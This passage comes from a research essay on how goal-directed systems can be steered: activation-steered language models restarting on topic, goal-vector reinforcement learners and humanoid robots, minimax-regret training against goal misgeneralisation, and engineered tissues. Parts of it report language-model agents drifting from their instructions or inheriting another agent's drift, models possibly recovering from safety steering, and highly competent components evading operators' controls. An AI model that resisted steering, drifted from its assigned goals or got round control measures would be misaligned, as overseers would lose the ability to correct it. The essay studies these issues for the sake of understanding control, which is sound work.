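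Reading off-topic text is enough to prompt the model to restart, so the restarts don't require it to detect tampering with its activations. In a control experiment, the team gave the off-topic openings to the same model without steering, as if the model had written them. It corrected itself in 7.0–13.5% of cases, more often than under steering, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded.

Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because the steering continues. Text that the steered model wrote after correcting itself scored 54.5 for relevance. Its text scored 30.4 when the researchers instead supplied a clean, on-topic opening of the same length, and 8.7 with no opening. Having relevant text to follow accounts for about half of the improvement. The rest could come from some internal process or from especially helpful wording in the correction. The comparison may also favour the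 corrections, because the researchers counted an episode as a recovery only if the answer improved.

It can be easier to train a model to restart than to make its restarts succeed. After training on invented examples of self-correction, Llama-3.1-8B restarted more often under steering, but its restarts were no more likely to succeed.

These results fit the view that such steering changes the topic but not the task. The question is still in the prompt, and the boosted feature acts as a disturbance, like extra Z1 in the cell or a misleading arrow in the Sokoban agent's plan. If the steering had given the model a new task, an answer about body positions would have fulfilled it, and there would have been nothing to correct. Still, without the reminder, the model failed to recover in more than 96% of trials, so if it has a target state here, it corrects deviations from it only weakly.

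Model size may not explain the difference, because the five models came from two families and also differed in design and training. McKenzie and colleagues counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a smaller model that drifted quietly back to the question. They also steered only towards irrelevant topics, and have not yet tested whether models can recover from vectors that make them more honest or more careful. If models can, steering will be less dependable as a safety measure.

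## Can an editable goal be built in from the start?

Researchers looked for goals in the maze, Craftax and Sokoban agents only after training. A designer can avoid that search by deciding before training where the goal will go. A goal-conditioned policy takes its goal as an input and is trained on many different goals. The reward depends on the current goal, so a network that ignores that input does badly.

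On the line of 21 squares, an agent that always earned its reward at +10 could manage with one rule for each of the other twenty squares. If the rewarded square varies and the agent receives its number, those twenty rules are no longer enough. The agent might learn to compare its own square's number with the goal's and step towards the goal. It might instead learn twenty rules for each of the 21 possible goals, or 420 rules in all. Writing −10 into the goal input sends either agent to −10, so even an agent with nothing but habits can have a writable goal. If someone lengthens the line and sets the goal to +15, the agent that compares numbers goes there, but the other has no rule for that goal.

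### Managers that set goals for workers

A goal input also lets one part of a system steer another. In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1992) built a hierarchy of managers to find a hidden target in a 32 × 32 maze. They divided the maze into quarters, divided each quarter again, and so on, with a manager for each area at each level. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west to the next area of that size, or a search of the current area. The level below received this order as part of its input, and only the lowest level moved the agent.

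Each worker saw only the order from directly above, at its own level of detail, and had to learn what the orders meant. It learned because its manager rewarded it for carrying out an order, even a mistaken one, and gave no reward for disobedience that happened to reach the manager's own goal. Lower levels could therefore learn to navigate before any level had found the target.

This system was slower at first than a standard learner without managers, then overtook it. The same happened after Dayan and Hinton moved the target. The lower levels had already learned how to get around, although the system was slow to stop searching the old place. The researchers did little to tune the learning settings, so the size of the advantage means little. But unlike the standard learner, their system had also learned moves that the current target never required. The drawback is that every worker must practise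 every order its manager might give, including useless ones.

### One vector for any reward

Five possible orders give a user few goals to choose from. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) introduces the forward-backward method, which is meant to let an agent explore its surroundings once, without any reward, and then act well for whatever reward someone chooses later. The method represents the goal as a list of d numbers, called z.

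The method starts from the fact that an agent's future reward depends on which situations it will reach and the reward in each. If the agent takes action a in situation s, its expected total reward is the sum, over every situation s′, of the expected number of future visits to s′ times the reward there. Later visits count for less: a visit t steps ahead counts as γ^t, where γ is just below 1. The visits depend on the surroundings and the agent's behavior, so an agent can learn to predict them before anyone has chosen a reward.

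A full table of visits would be far too large, so the method trains two networks that compress it. The forward network, F, summarises where an action leads, and the backward network, B, summarises how a place can be reached. Each outputs d numbers. Training adjusts them until

expected visits to s′ ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from s′, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Multiplying both sides by the reward r(s′) and summing over all situations gives the expected total reward:

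total reward ≈ F(s, a, z) · z, where z = E[r(s)B(s)]

The E stands for an average over the training data. To set a goal, the user averages B over the data, weighting each situation by its reward. The agent then picks the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.

F takes z as an input because an agent with a different goal will visit different places. This makes the method circular, since F predicts the behaviour that F produces. Training repeatedly picks a random z and adjusts the networks so that their predictions agree from one step to the next. The predicted visits from the current situation should equal the present visit plus γ times the predicted visits from the next situation. Training uses no reward. Touati and Ollivier proved that if the networks satisfy the equations exactly, the agent's behaviour is optimal for every bounded reward. If training is imperfect, the agent's loss of reward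 is proportional to the error.

They tested the method in mazes, on a simulated robot arm and in the video game Ms. Pacman. With enough numbers in z, it matched a method trained specifically to reach chosen places. After training, it could also take goals that the other method could not. To send the agent to one place and keep it out of another, they set z to B(target) − λB(forbidden), where λ sets the strength of the prohibition. The agent went round the forbidden area without further training. The evidence for these more complex goals is example routes rather than success rates.

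### Rewards that cancel out

The user can write any reward into z, but some rewards leave nothing there. Suppose an agent stands at a crossroads with a room on each side, the training data cover the four rooms equally, and z has only two numbers. Let B be (1, 0) for the east room, (−1, 0) for the west, (0, 1) for the north and (0, −1) for the south. Let F for each action be twice the B of the room it leads to, so F is (2, 0) for going east. The scores F · z are then:

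| Reward | z | East | West | North | South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in the east room | (0.25, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in the east and north rooms | (0.25, 0.25) | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 1 in the east and west rooms | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in the east room, −1 in the north | (0.25, −0.25) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The first two rewards work. The third makes either the east or the west room a good choice, but the two rooms' contributions to z cancel, so the agent has no reason to prefer them to the empty rooms. The fourth should send the agent east, but the south room looks just as good because this code can't distinguish avoiding the north from seeking the south. More generally, Touati and Ollivier state that the method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero.

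Four numbers, one for each room, would solve the problem here, but a realistic environment has far too many situations to give each its own number. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact solution needs at least as many numbers as there are combinations of situation and action. With fewer, the error in predicted reward is arbitrarily large for some rewards. This result concerns the worst cases and doesn't show how common they are. Touati and Ollivier expected a short z to preserve the broad layout of a reward and blur its details. When they used a z of 25 numbers in a small maze, their agent often stopped right beside its goal.

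The circular training can also fail. Zheng and colleagues tested the original method in a toy world with three situations and three actions, where they could calculate the correct answer. It had not reached that answer after 100,000 training steps. Their simpler version predicts only the visits of the policy that collected the data, then improves on that policy once. It reached its own correct answer in the toy world and outperformed the original in eight of ten harder test domains. For a simulated four-legged robot, the average score rose from 246 to 645. However, one round of improvement may not be enough to find the best behaviour.

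Some goals don't fit this format. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) considers goals that are not sums of rewards, such as choosing evenly between two options. The original method may produce an agent that always makes the same choice in the same situation, and such an agent can never satisfy that goal. Even so, z can express far more goals than Dayan and Hinton's five orders.

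### Humanoids with a goal vector

*Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to build Meta Motivo, which controls a simulated human body. Because the body is unstable, random exploration is unlikely to teach the controller anything useful, so the team added about 29 hours of recorded human movement. They trained the controller to raise F · z plus a second score for moving like the people in the recordings.

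Users can give Meta Motivo a reward, a pose to reach or a movement to copy, and the method turns each into z. On 45 rewards, it achieved 61% of the performance of specialist controllers trained separately for each one. It reached 48% of 50 chosen poses, compared with the specialists' 98%, and copied 83% of movements it had not trained on, compared with their 94%. A larger version scored 72% on rewards, 66% on poses and 84% on copying. These are good results for a controller that needs about 12 seconds to process a new reward and run a short episode, whereas each specialist needs its own training.

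Meta Motivo's behavior also reflects a goal that its user did not write. Judges found it more human-like than the specialists in 83% of the reward tasks, because the second score shaped everything it learned. Users will often welcome this, but they can't use z to change how much weight training gave to human-like movement. They also can't use z to make the controller fetch a cup, because it senses only its own body.

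Some failures arise when the user's reward is converted into z. The usual method picks the z that best reproduces the reward on average across sampled situations. If most of those situations earn little reward, the fit can be good for them but poor for the few that earn the most. In *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026) started from the usual z and adjusted it to separate high-reward situations from low-reward ones. This improved performance on 42 of 45 humanoid tasks without changing the network. A goal edit may therefore fail because z was chosen badly, even when the network's goal input and skills are sound.

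Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *BFM-Zero*, applied the approach to a real humanoid robot with 29 joints. They gave it the vector for standing with its arms out, then kicked it, shoved it and dragged it to the floor. Each time, it stepped back or got up and returned to the pose, with z unchanged. The pose is a target state in the thermostat's sense, because the robot returns to it after disturbances that nobody described to it. When the requested pose was impossible, the robot settled into a similar one. Goals given as rewards were less dependable. The team calculated z from a random sample of situations, and for one reward a few of these samples produced very poor behaviour.

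In the robot's hardest test, the team fixed a 4 kg weight to its torso. With the original vector for standing on one leg, the robot became unstable and hit something within five seconds. The team then searched for a better vector, and the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds with no change to the network's weights. The desired pose was the same in both cases, so the vector z cannot describe only the goal. Similarly, someone whose heating always falls short can get a room to 20 °C by setting the thermostat to 24.5 °C, but they have to know something about the heating system.

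*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models of this kind adapt to new rewards in a fixed environment but fail to adapt when the environment changes. This is unsurprising because F holds predictions about where actions lead in one particular environment.

### When the agent pursues something other than its input

An agent given one goal can head for another. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* studies an agent that gets no reward and learns only which places tend to follow which. It represents each place s as a vector, ψ(s), and picks actions that lead towards places whose vectors are similar to the goal's. The researchers proved that, under one assumption about training, the agent in effect maximises the total of ψ(s) · ψ(g) over the places it passes through, where g is the goal. The agent therefore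 favours places whose vectors resemble the goal's, wherever those places are.

To test this, the researchers moved the agent's starting point closer to the goal at several stages of training. The agent headed for the nearest region whose representation resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led to the goal itself. In the earlier experiment, it had likewise detoured through a patch whose representation the researchers had changed to match the goal's. When they gave a whole room the opposite of the goal's vector, the agent avoided the room and found another way round.

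The mismatch helps the agent explore during training. At first, every place looks much like the goal. Each unsuccessful trip makes the places along the way look less like it, so the agent moves on to places it has not tried. Once it has found the goal, the places along the successful path come to resemble the goal more. The agent's behaviour should therefore match its goal input better as it learns, but someone can't tell how closely they match by reading the input alone.

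A better code for the goal might prevent some of these errors. *Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) sets two requirements for such a code. It must keep enough information for the agent to find the best route from anywhere, and it must discard details that are irrelevant to reaching the goal. A photograph of the goal meets the first requirement but not the second, because it also records light and shadows, so an agent might treat photographs taken at noon and at dusk as different goals.

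Park and colleagues describe a goal by its distance from every possible starting point, counted in steps. For the third of four squares in a row, the code is (2, 1, 0, 1). An agent on the first square can tell from these numbers that moving to the second will bring it closer. The noon and dusk photographs show the same square, so they get the same code. Park and colleagues proved that this code meets both requirements, the second on the assumption that every observation belongs to exactly one underlying state. A complete list would be too long for a real robot, so they train a network to estimate the distances and use its summary of the goal instead. This consistently improved performance across 20 simulated tasks. However, the code can only describe a place to reach. A request to reach the same place while avoiding another would have the same list of distances, so the prohibition would be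 lost.

Timing can also determine whether a system responds to new information. In *Dynamic Manipulation with World-Action Models via Counterfactual Planning*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied robot policies trained on demonstrations with stationary objects. The researchers moved the target and measured how far the planned grasp moved with it. At the start of one task, the grasp shifted by 0.885 cm for each centimetre the target moved. After 48 actions, it shifted by only 0.063 cm, so the robot kept reaching for where the target had been.

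The likely reason is that the demonstrations never paired a half-extended arm with a target somewhere else, so the arm's position reliably predicted what came next. The team got better results by editing the camera image to show the robot in a familiar starting position, with the target where they expected it to be. This edit changed an object's location, not the robot's goal. But a goal input could lose its influence in the same way if training never changes the goal partway through a task.

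### Written instructions

Most people who steer a language model give it a goal in writing. They can ask for anything a sentence can describe, and they can easily read and change the instruction without knowing anything about the network. But the instruction shows only what someone asked for. To find out what the model is pursuing, we still have to watch its behaviour or examine its activations, as with the agent that headed for places resembling its goal.

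Habits from training can interfere with instructions. For example, the language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes sometimes picked up a useless key, even though its prompt named only the goal square. A developer who notices such a habit can try adding an instruction against it, without retraining the model or finding the responsible weights. But even if the instruction works, the habit is still in the weights and may reappear when the instruction is missing.

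An instruction can also lose influence as a task goes on. *Technical Report* (2025) calls this goal drift. It gave language model agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones, in tasks that ran to more than 100,000 tokens of text. All the agents tended to drift more when a long task required them to adapt and when other text pushed them towards a different goal, though some held to their instructions much better than others. The instruction was still in the text, so its presence did not guarantee that the agents would follow it.

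*Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models resist direct pressure better. In one test, agents ran a fictional hedge fund with instructions to maximise profit, and most of the recent models kept to that goal when other messages pushed them to abandon it. But when the researchers gave the stronger models the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, these models often continued the drift.

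One plausible explanation is that a language model learns from its training text to continue a document consistently with what came before. A long record of trades made for some other purpose then works as a second goal input, even though nobody wrote it as an instruction. This resembles the robot whose half-extended arm influenced its behavior more than the target's new position did. Both systems had the correct information, but also a history that favored a different action. Periodically restating the goal or starting again with a clean record might help, but the drift results alone don't show how much.

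### Who may write the goal?

If a designer can easily change a system's goal, so can anyone else with access. Bacteria with the antithetic controller respond to HSL no matter who adds it. Meta Motivo likewise has no mechanism for checking whether its z came from its owner or an intruder. A better goal input makes this problem more serious, because whoever writes to it can direct the system's full skill toward a new goal.

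Dayan and Hinton describe their managers as having "absolute power" over the levels below. Their workers learn to obey even mistaken orders, which makes them easy to steer but unable to act as a check on a bad manager. Each worker takes orders from only one source, so the arrangement is safe if that source is sound and the connection is secure. An agent that takes its goals from several people needs a rule for deciding between them.

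As a precaution, designers can keep some preferences out of the writable goal, z. When Touati and Ollivier put a forbidden area into z, the prohibition lasted only until someone wrote a new z. Li and colleagues instead trained their robot with penalties for unsafe movements, such as pushing a joint to its limit, whatever z it was following. The effect of those penalties remains when the goal changes, although training only discourages such movements and can't rule them out. But a preference in the weights is hard to correct if the designer got it wrong. Designers therefore have to decide which goals users may change, which goals only designers may change, and how they will revise the goals that users can't.

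Access is harder to control in language models because instructions arrive in the same stream of text as everything else. Developers train models to follow an instruction hierarchy, in which an operator's instructions, for example, outrank those in a web page. This should help when two instructions openly conflict, but *Inherited Goal Drift* found that how well a model follows the hierarchy poorly predicts how well it resists drift. Ranking the sources of instructions may offer little protection against drift caused by a record of past actions, because the record contains no instruction to refuse.

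Making a model hold firmly to its goal is not a complete solution either. *Inherited Goal Drift* points out that deceptive agents are currently less dangerous because agents can't pursue goals steadily over long tasks. A model that resisted every attempt to change its goal would resist intruders, but its legitimate operators would also find it hard to correct. It therefore needs a reliable way to tell whose changes to accept. A locked cover can control who changes a thermostat's setting, and it works the same way at any setting. A language model's developers can label each piece of text with its source and stop outsiders from forging the labels, but the model still has to learn to respect them.

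## Can a component be steered without access to its goal?

People trained dogs and horses for thousands of years before anyone knew how a brain works. Farmers use fences to change where cattle graze without changing the animals' appetites, and AI developers retrain networks they can't interpret. If reward, constraint or retraining can steer a system whose goal nobody can find, then steering doesn't require an exposed goal interface.

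### Steering by reward

Levin (2024), in *The Multiscale Wisdom of the Body*, describes learning as an interface that hides the details beneath it. A trainer who uses that interface relies on a goal the animal already has. Food works as a reward because the animal is hungry, so the trainer has to know something the animal wants, but not where the brain stores that goal.

Training an animal with rewards can take many trials. Suppose a task has ten actions in a fixed order, and an untrained animal picks each one at random from four possibilities. It will get the whole sequence right about once in 4^10 attempts, or roughly a million. Trainers avoid this by shaping, which means rewarding a short piece of the task until the animal performs it reliably, then requiring a little more. Each new action then takes about four attempts to find, or 40 for all ten, plus practice. Shaping requires the trainer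 to know how to divide up the task, but not to understand the brain. *Adaptive algorithms for shaping behavior* points out that trainers mostly choose the steps from experience and rules of thumb, and that it is unclear whether their choices are close to the best even for simple tasks.

In 2022, Levin predicted that the same method could train tissues to build a chosen anatomical shape, with nutrients or endorphins as rewards and shocks as punishments. He wrote that his laboratory was already testing this. In February 2026, Levin and Resnik still described such training as a direction for research, and no one seems to have published an experiment that trained a tissue's shape by reward.

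The nearest experiment trained the activity of nerve tissue. In *Goal-Directed Learning in Cortical Organoids*, Robbins, Schweiger and colleagues trained brain organoids, small clumps of brain tissue grown in the laboratory, here from mouse cells, to balance a pole on a moving cart in a computer simulation. Electrical signals carried information to and from the organoid, and software chose further signals to train it. *Lab-Grown Brain Tissue Learned to Balance a Pole* (2026) reports that the win rate rose from 4.5% to 46%. The University of California's *Organoid Training System and Methods* reports that, for most organoids, signals chosen by the software worked better than random signals or none.

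This is good evidence that someone can train living tissue without decoding it first. But Science News' *Clumps of mouse brain cells can learn to play a virtual game* reports that the organoids soon lost the skill, so the training would fail the test of lasting. A higher win rate also doesn't show that keeping the pole upright had become the organoid's goal. The organoid could have learned responses to particular signals, like the rat that keeps pressing a lever out of habit.

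Engineered bacteria have also learned, with more help from researchers. In *A genetically encoded local learning rule enables physical learning in engineered bacteria*, separate cultures represented possible moves in noughts and crosses. The researchers converted each culture's red and green fluorescence into a weight and used a rule outside the bacteria to choose the available move with the highest score. When the bacteria lost, the researchers identified the cultures that represented the losing moves and exposed only those to an antibiotic, to change their weights for later games.

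The researchers therefore did one of the hardest parts of learning themselves. They decided what had caused the loss, a task AI researchers call credit assignment. Levin notes that when a rat learns to press a lever for food, no single cell both touches the lever and receives the food, so something has to connect the two events across the whole animal. The rat's nervous system does this within seconds. A tissue that took two weeks to grow the right shape would have to connect a reward at the end with what its cells had done during that time, and nobody has shown that tissues can do this.

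Cells have simpler forms of memory. Levin reports that in computer models of gene networks, a signal that at first has no effect can trigger a response after repeated pairing with one that already does, as a bell did for Pavlov's dogs. *Engineering Basal Cognition* cites evidence that single human cells remember spaced signals better than signals in quick succession. *Learning epithelial elasticity via local tension remodeling* models a sheet of cells whose junctions adjust to past tension, and an earlier version of the paper finds that repeated stretching can change the elasticity of the whole sheet. In some conditions the trained sheet gets wider when stretched, whereas most materials get narrower. This training uses no reward, and the experimenter has to know which stretches produce which result. It makes Levin's prediction a little more plausible, because it suggests that tissues may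 be able to store a history of what has happened to them. For the prediction to hold, they would also have to treat some outcomes as better than others.

### Steering by constraint

In Levin's example, locking the refrigerator to keep oneself from eating at midnight works without any learning. The same approach can shape living tissue. BIST's *Scientists create living tissues capable of changing shape in a programmed manner* describes an experiment in which researchers drew lines on a flat surface with a protein that cells stick to, and surrounded the lines with a polymer that cells don't stick to. The cells lined up along the pattern, except at certain points where their directions could not all match. The researchers chose the locations of these points, which determine where the tissue generates force. When they peeled the sheet of cells off the surface, the forces changed its shape as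 planned.

The researchers didn't have to find a target shape inside the cells, and there may not have been one. But they needed to know how the cells' directions produce forces and how those forces bend the sheet, a kind of detail that someone resetting a thermostat can ignore.

McShea (2012), in *Upper-directed systems*, argues that all systems that seem to pursue goals have something like this arrangement, in which an entity moves within a larger structure that guides it without fixing every step. In a simple case, a food gradient in the water surrounds a bacterium and directs it towards the food. If a current knocks the bacterium off course, the gradient still guides it back. An experimenter can send the bacterium somewhere else by moving the food.

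The guidance can be quite loose. Suppose a walker takes 100 steps along a line, each with a 60% chance of going up the gradient and a 40% chance of going down. On average it finishes 20 steps higher, give or take about 10. With even odds it would make no progress on average. If it always went up, it would climb fastest on open ground but could get stuck behind the first wall, since getting round a wall can mean moving down the gradient for a while. McShea (2016), in *Freedom and purpose in biology*, similarly places goal-directed behaviour at intermediate levels of freedom and upper direction, with the two in "a delicate balance".

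This account suits biological parts that may have no goals of their own. Bourrat and Barron argue that a part that can maintain itself and reproduce only in its place within a larger unit is a poor candidate for goal-directedness, and that people who attribute a goal to it are often mistaking a property of the whole for a property of the part. Even if they are right about tissues, that doesn't rule out steering by constraint, because the walker climbs without storing a destination.

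Steering a component without access to its goal still requires a target somewhere. *Image-guided optogenetic spatiotemporal tissue patterning using μPatternScope* describes a system in which a computer monitors cells through a microscope and adjusts the light that controls them. The target is in the software, where the experimenter can edit it. If a component's own goal is inaccessible, it may therefore be possible to put an editable one in its surroundings. But the surroundings must then keep steering the component. If someone switches off the light, nothing in the cells preserves the new target.

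### Retraining and the cheese in the corner

Retraining changes the component itself, whether or not its weights store a goal. The main danger is goal misgeneralisation. For example, Langosco and colleagues' maze agents learned to go to the corner where the cheese had been during training.

An obvious remedy is to train on some mazes with the cheese elsewhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines how many such mazes are enough and whether training can be made to focus on them. It defines a situation as "distinguishing" if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still do badly at the intended one.

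Suppose reaching the cheese earns 1, missing it earns 0, and 1% of the training mazes are distinguishing, meaning the cheese is not in the corner. An agent that always finds the cheese averages 1, and one that always goes to the corner averages 0.99. Training rarely finds the best agent. If it stops at any agent within 0.02 of the best, it may stop at the one that goes to the corner. The paper proves more generally that if the share of distinguishing situations is no larger than how far training may stop short of the best average, ordinary training can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly after deployment.

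The alternative is to train on regret, which is the best possible score in a maze minus the agent's score. The corner-seeking agent has an average regret of 0.01, but its regret is 1 in a distinguishing maze, where the cheese is away from the corner. In the minimax-regret method, an adversary looks for the mazes where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. As long as the agent ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner.

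An agent that acts perfectly in every maze has zero regret everywhere, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. If training with this method gets within 0.02 of that minimum, the agent's regret is at most 0.02 in every maze, and therefore also on average over any mixture of mazes. The designer doesn't have to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn. In its basic form, the proof assumes that the agent can see which maze it is in. It covers only the mazes the adversary can choose.

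### How well the method worked

The tests of this idea used three simulated worlds. In the first, a mouse looked for cheese that was usually in the top-left corner of a maze. In the second, the cheese was usually on a dish, so the mouse might learn to look for dishes. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training levels mostly had 3 keys and 10 chests, which made every key worth collecting, but the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so most keys were useless.

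The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 and tested every agent only on distinguishing levels. Ordinary training drew levels at random. The simpler of two adversarial methods saved and reused levels where the agent had high regret. The more flexible one, called ACCEL, also made small random changes to those levels. Calculating regret requires the best possible score on a level. In some runs the researchers computed this exactly, and in others they used the highest score the agent had ever achieved on that level.

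With ordinary training, the agents learned the intended goal in the corner and key worlds only once about 10% of the levels were distinguishing. About 1% was enough in the dish world, and Langosco and colleagues had found 2% sufficient in a different game. In the corner world, all the adversarial methods succeeded at 1%. ACCEL with exact regret did well in all three worlds at every share above zero, including 1 in 100,000. This is impressive because levels that rare have almost no effect on the average score.

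The practical methods were less reliable. Each failed when the share of distinguishing levels was too low, and methods that could only reuse levels could not succeed if no distinguishing level ever came up. ACCEL could still succeed in that case, but only if someone had allowed its random changes to move the cheese out of the corner.

In the key world, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training. High scores are hard to reach by chance in levels with few chests, so the agent's best past score can be far below the best possible score. For example, if an agent could open three chests but opens exactly one every time, its estimated regret is 0 but its true regret is 2. The adversary would then drop the level even though the agent still needed to practise on it.

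The method also needs the reward to be correct in the unusual situations it finds. If the designer's reward is wrong when the cheese is not in the corner, the adversary will train the agent thoroughly on that mistake. The tests measure the agents' scores, so they don't show what goal, if any, the networks represent.

### Comparing the four routes

Here is how each route compares with editing the goal directly, assuming that the system has a goal someone can edit:

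| | Editing the goal | Reward | Constraint | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | High until someone finds the goal, then low for each change | Many trials and well-chosen steps | Knowledge of how the surroundings act on the component, and often upkeep | A reliable reward and a lot of computation |
| Precision | High if the goal is separable | Limited to what the trainer can recognise and reward | Usually coarse, since it rules out some actions and leaves the rest | Good in the situations that training covers |
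| Speed | Immediate | Slow | Immediate once the barrier is in place | Slow, but the result then runs without help |
| How to check it | Read the goal, then test the behaviour | Devalue the outcome and see whether the behaviour changes | Look for ways round the barrier | Test situations where the intended goal and likely substitutes call for different actions |
| Unfamiliar conditions | The goal carries over, though the skills may not | The animal may have learned a cue or a habit | Control ends where the barrier does | Goal misgeneralisation |

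The editing column fits a thermostat fairly well and a robot with a goal vector less well. It doesn't fit what researchers have achieved in networks trained on a single goal. The edits to the maze agent probably changed a belief rather than its goal, and the weight transplants in Craftax first required a retrained copy. Retraining is currently the better method for such networks, despite its risks. In tissues, researchers have produced planned shapes using constraint, but not using reward.

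The routes can also be combined. A dog trainer uses a lead as well as food, and the minimax-regret method uses both retraining and control over the agent's surroundings. An experiment that steered one system towards the same result by each of the four routes would allow a much better comparison than this table, which draws on very different systems.

### Does a more competent component help?

Levin argues for working with competent parts because they supply the means of reaching a goal. In one of his examples, researchers used an ion channel to give cells in other parts of a frog embryo the voltage normally found where an eye will form. The cells built an eye, even on the gut. When the researchers changed too few cells to make an eye, those cells recruited their neighbours. The drug monensin triggers growth of a tail at a tail wound and a leg at a leg wound, so the experimenter doesn't have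 to specify which one to build.

A competent component can also defeat an intervention. When researchers put planarians in barium, which blocks potassium channels, the worms' heads degenerated. The worms soon regrew heads that could tolerate barium, after changing the activity of only a handful of genes, even though planarians probably never encountered barium during their evolution. Blocking the channels therefore kept the worms headless only briefly. Levin thinks many drugs fail because the body adapts to them in a similar way.

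The same ability is at work in both cases, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a component has several independent ways of reaching its goal, and each has a 10% chance of working in the present conditions:

| Ways to reach the goal | Chance that at least one works | Chance that none works |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% |
| 5 | 41% | 59% |
| 20 | 88% | 12% |

A more competent component has more ways to reach its goal. This makes it easier to steer when its goal agrees with the operator's, and harder when it doesn't, because the operator then has to block every method. An operator trying to block 20 methods will usually fail. Similarly, a locked refrigerator will stop someone too lazy to look for the keys, but stopping a more determined person would take a better lock.

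A quick learner needs fewer trials when trained with rewards, but it may also find a way to earn the reward that the trainer didn't intend. A clever dog that gets food for bringing back sticks might start collecting sticks that nobody threw.

On retraining, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* cites a warning by Ngo and colleagues that making a system more capable without correcting its goal could make matters worse, because the system would pursue the wrong goal more effectively. The paper replies that more capable systems would also make better adversaries, which could find or create the rare situations that reveal a wrong goal. I find this reply only partly convincing. In the key world, inaccurate regret estimates misled the more flexible adversary most, so a capable adversary is useful only if its regret estimates are accurate enough.

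Levin's solution is to change the component's goal, so that it has no reason to resist. He compares this to getting the system's "buy-in". That makes sense for a component with a single goal, but it is harder with many components, as his frog embryos show. Several eye spots often appeared early on, but usually only one became an eye. Levin explains this as a conflict between the altered cells, which were now trying to build eyes, and their neighbours, which were still trying to build gut. Similarly, a language model can return to its original question while someone is still steering it off topic.

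### What remains of the word "only"

A component can be steered without access to its goal. Trainers steer pigeons this way, and patterned surfaces steer sheets of cells that may not have goals at all. Judging by their behaviour, retraining has also replaced a wrong goal in agents with the intended one, even though nobody had located the wrong goal.

Reward fails the test of readability because giving an animal food doesn't let the trainer read what the animal is now pursuing. This counts against the possible defense that reward is itself a goal interface.

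If a component's goal conflicts with the operator's, methods that leave the goal in place will tend to need more effort as the component becomes more competent. Changing the goal avoids this. Reward or retraining can sometimes change the goal without direct access, but the operator then has to infer the new goal from behaviour, which always fits more than one goal. With an interface that exposed the goal, the operator could look for a mistake before the component acted on it.
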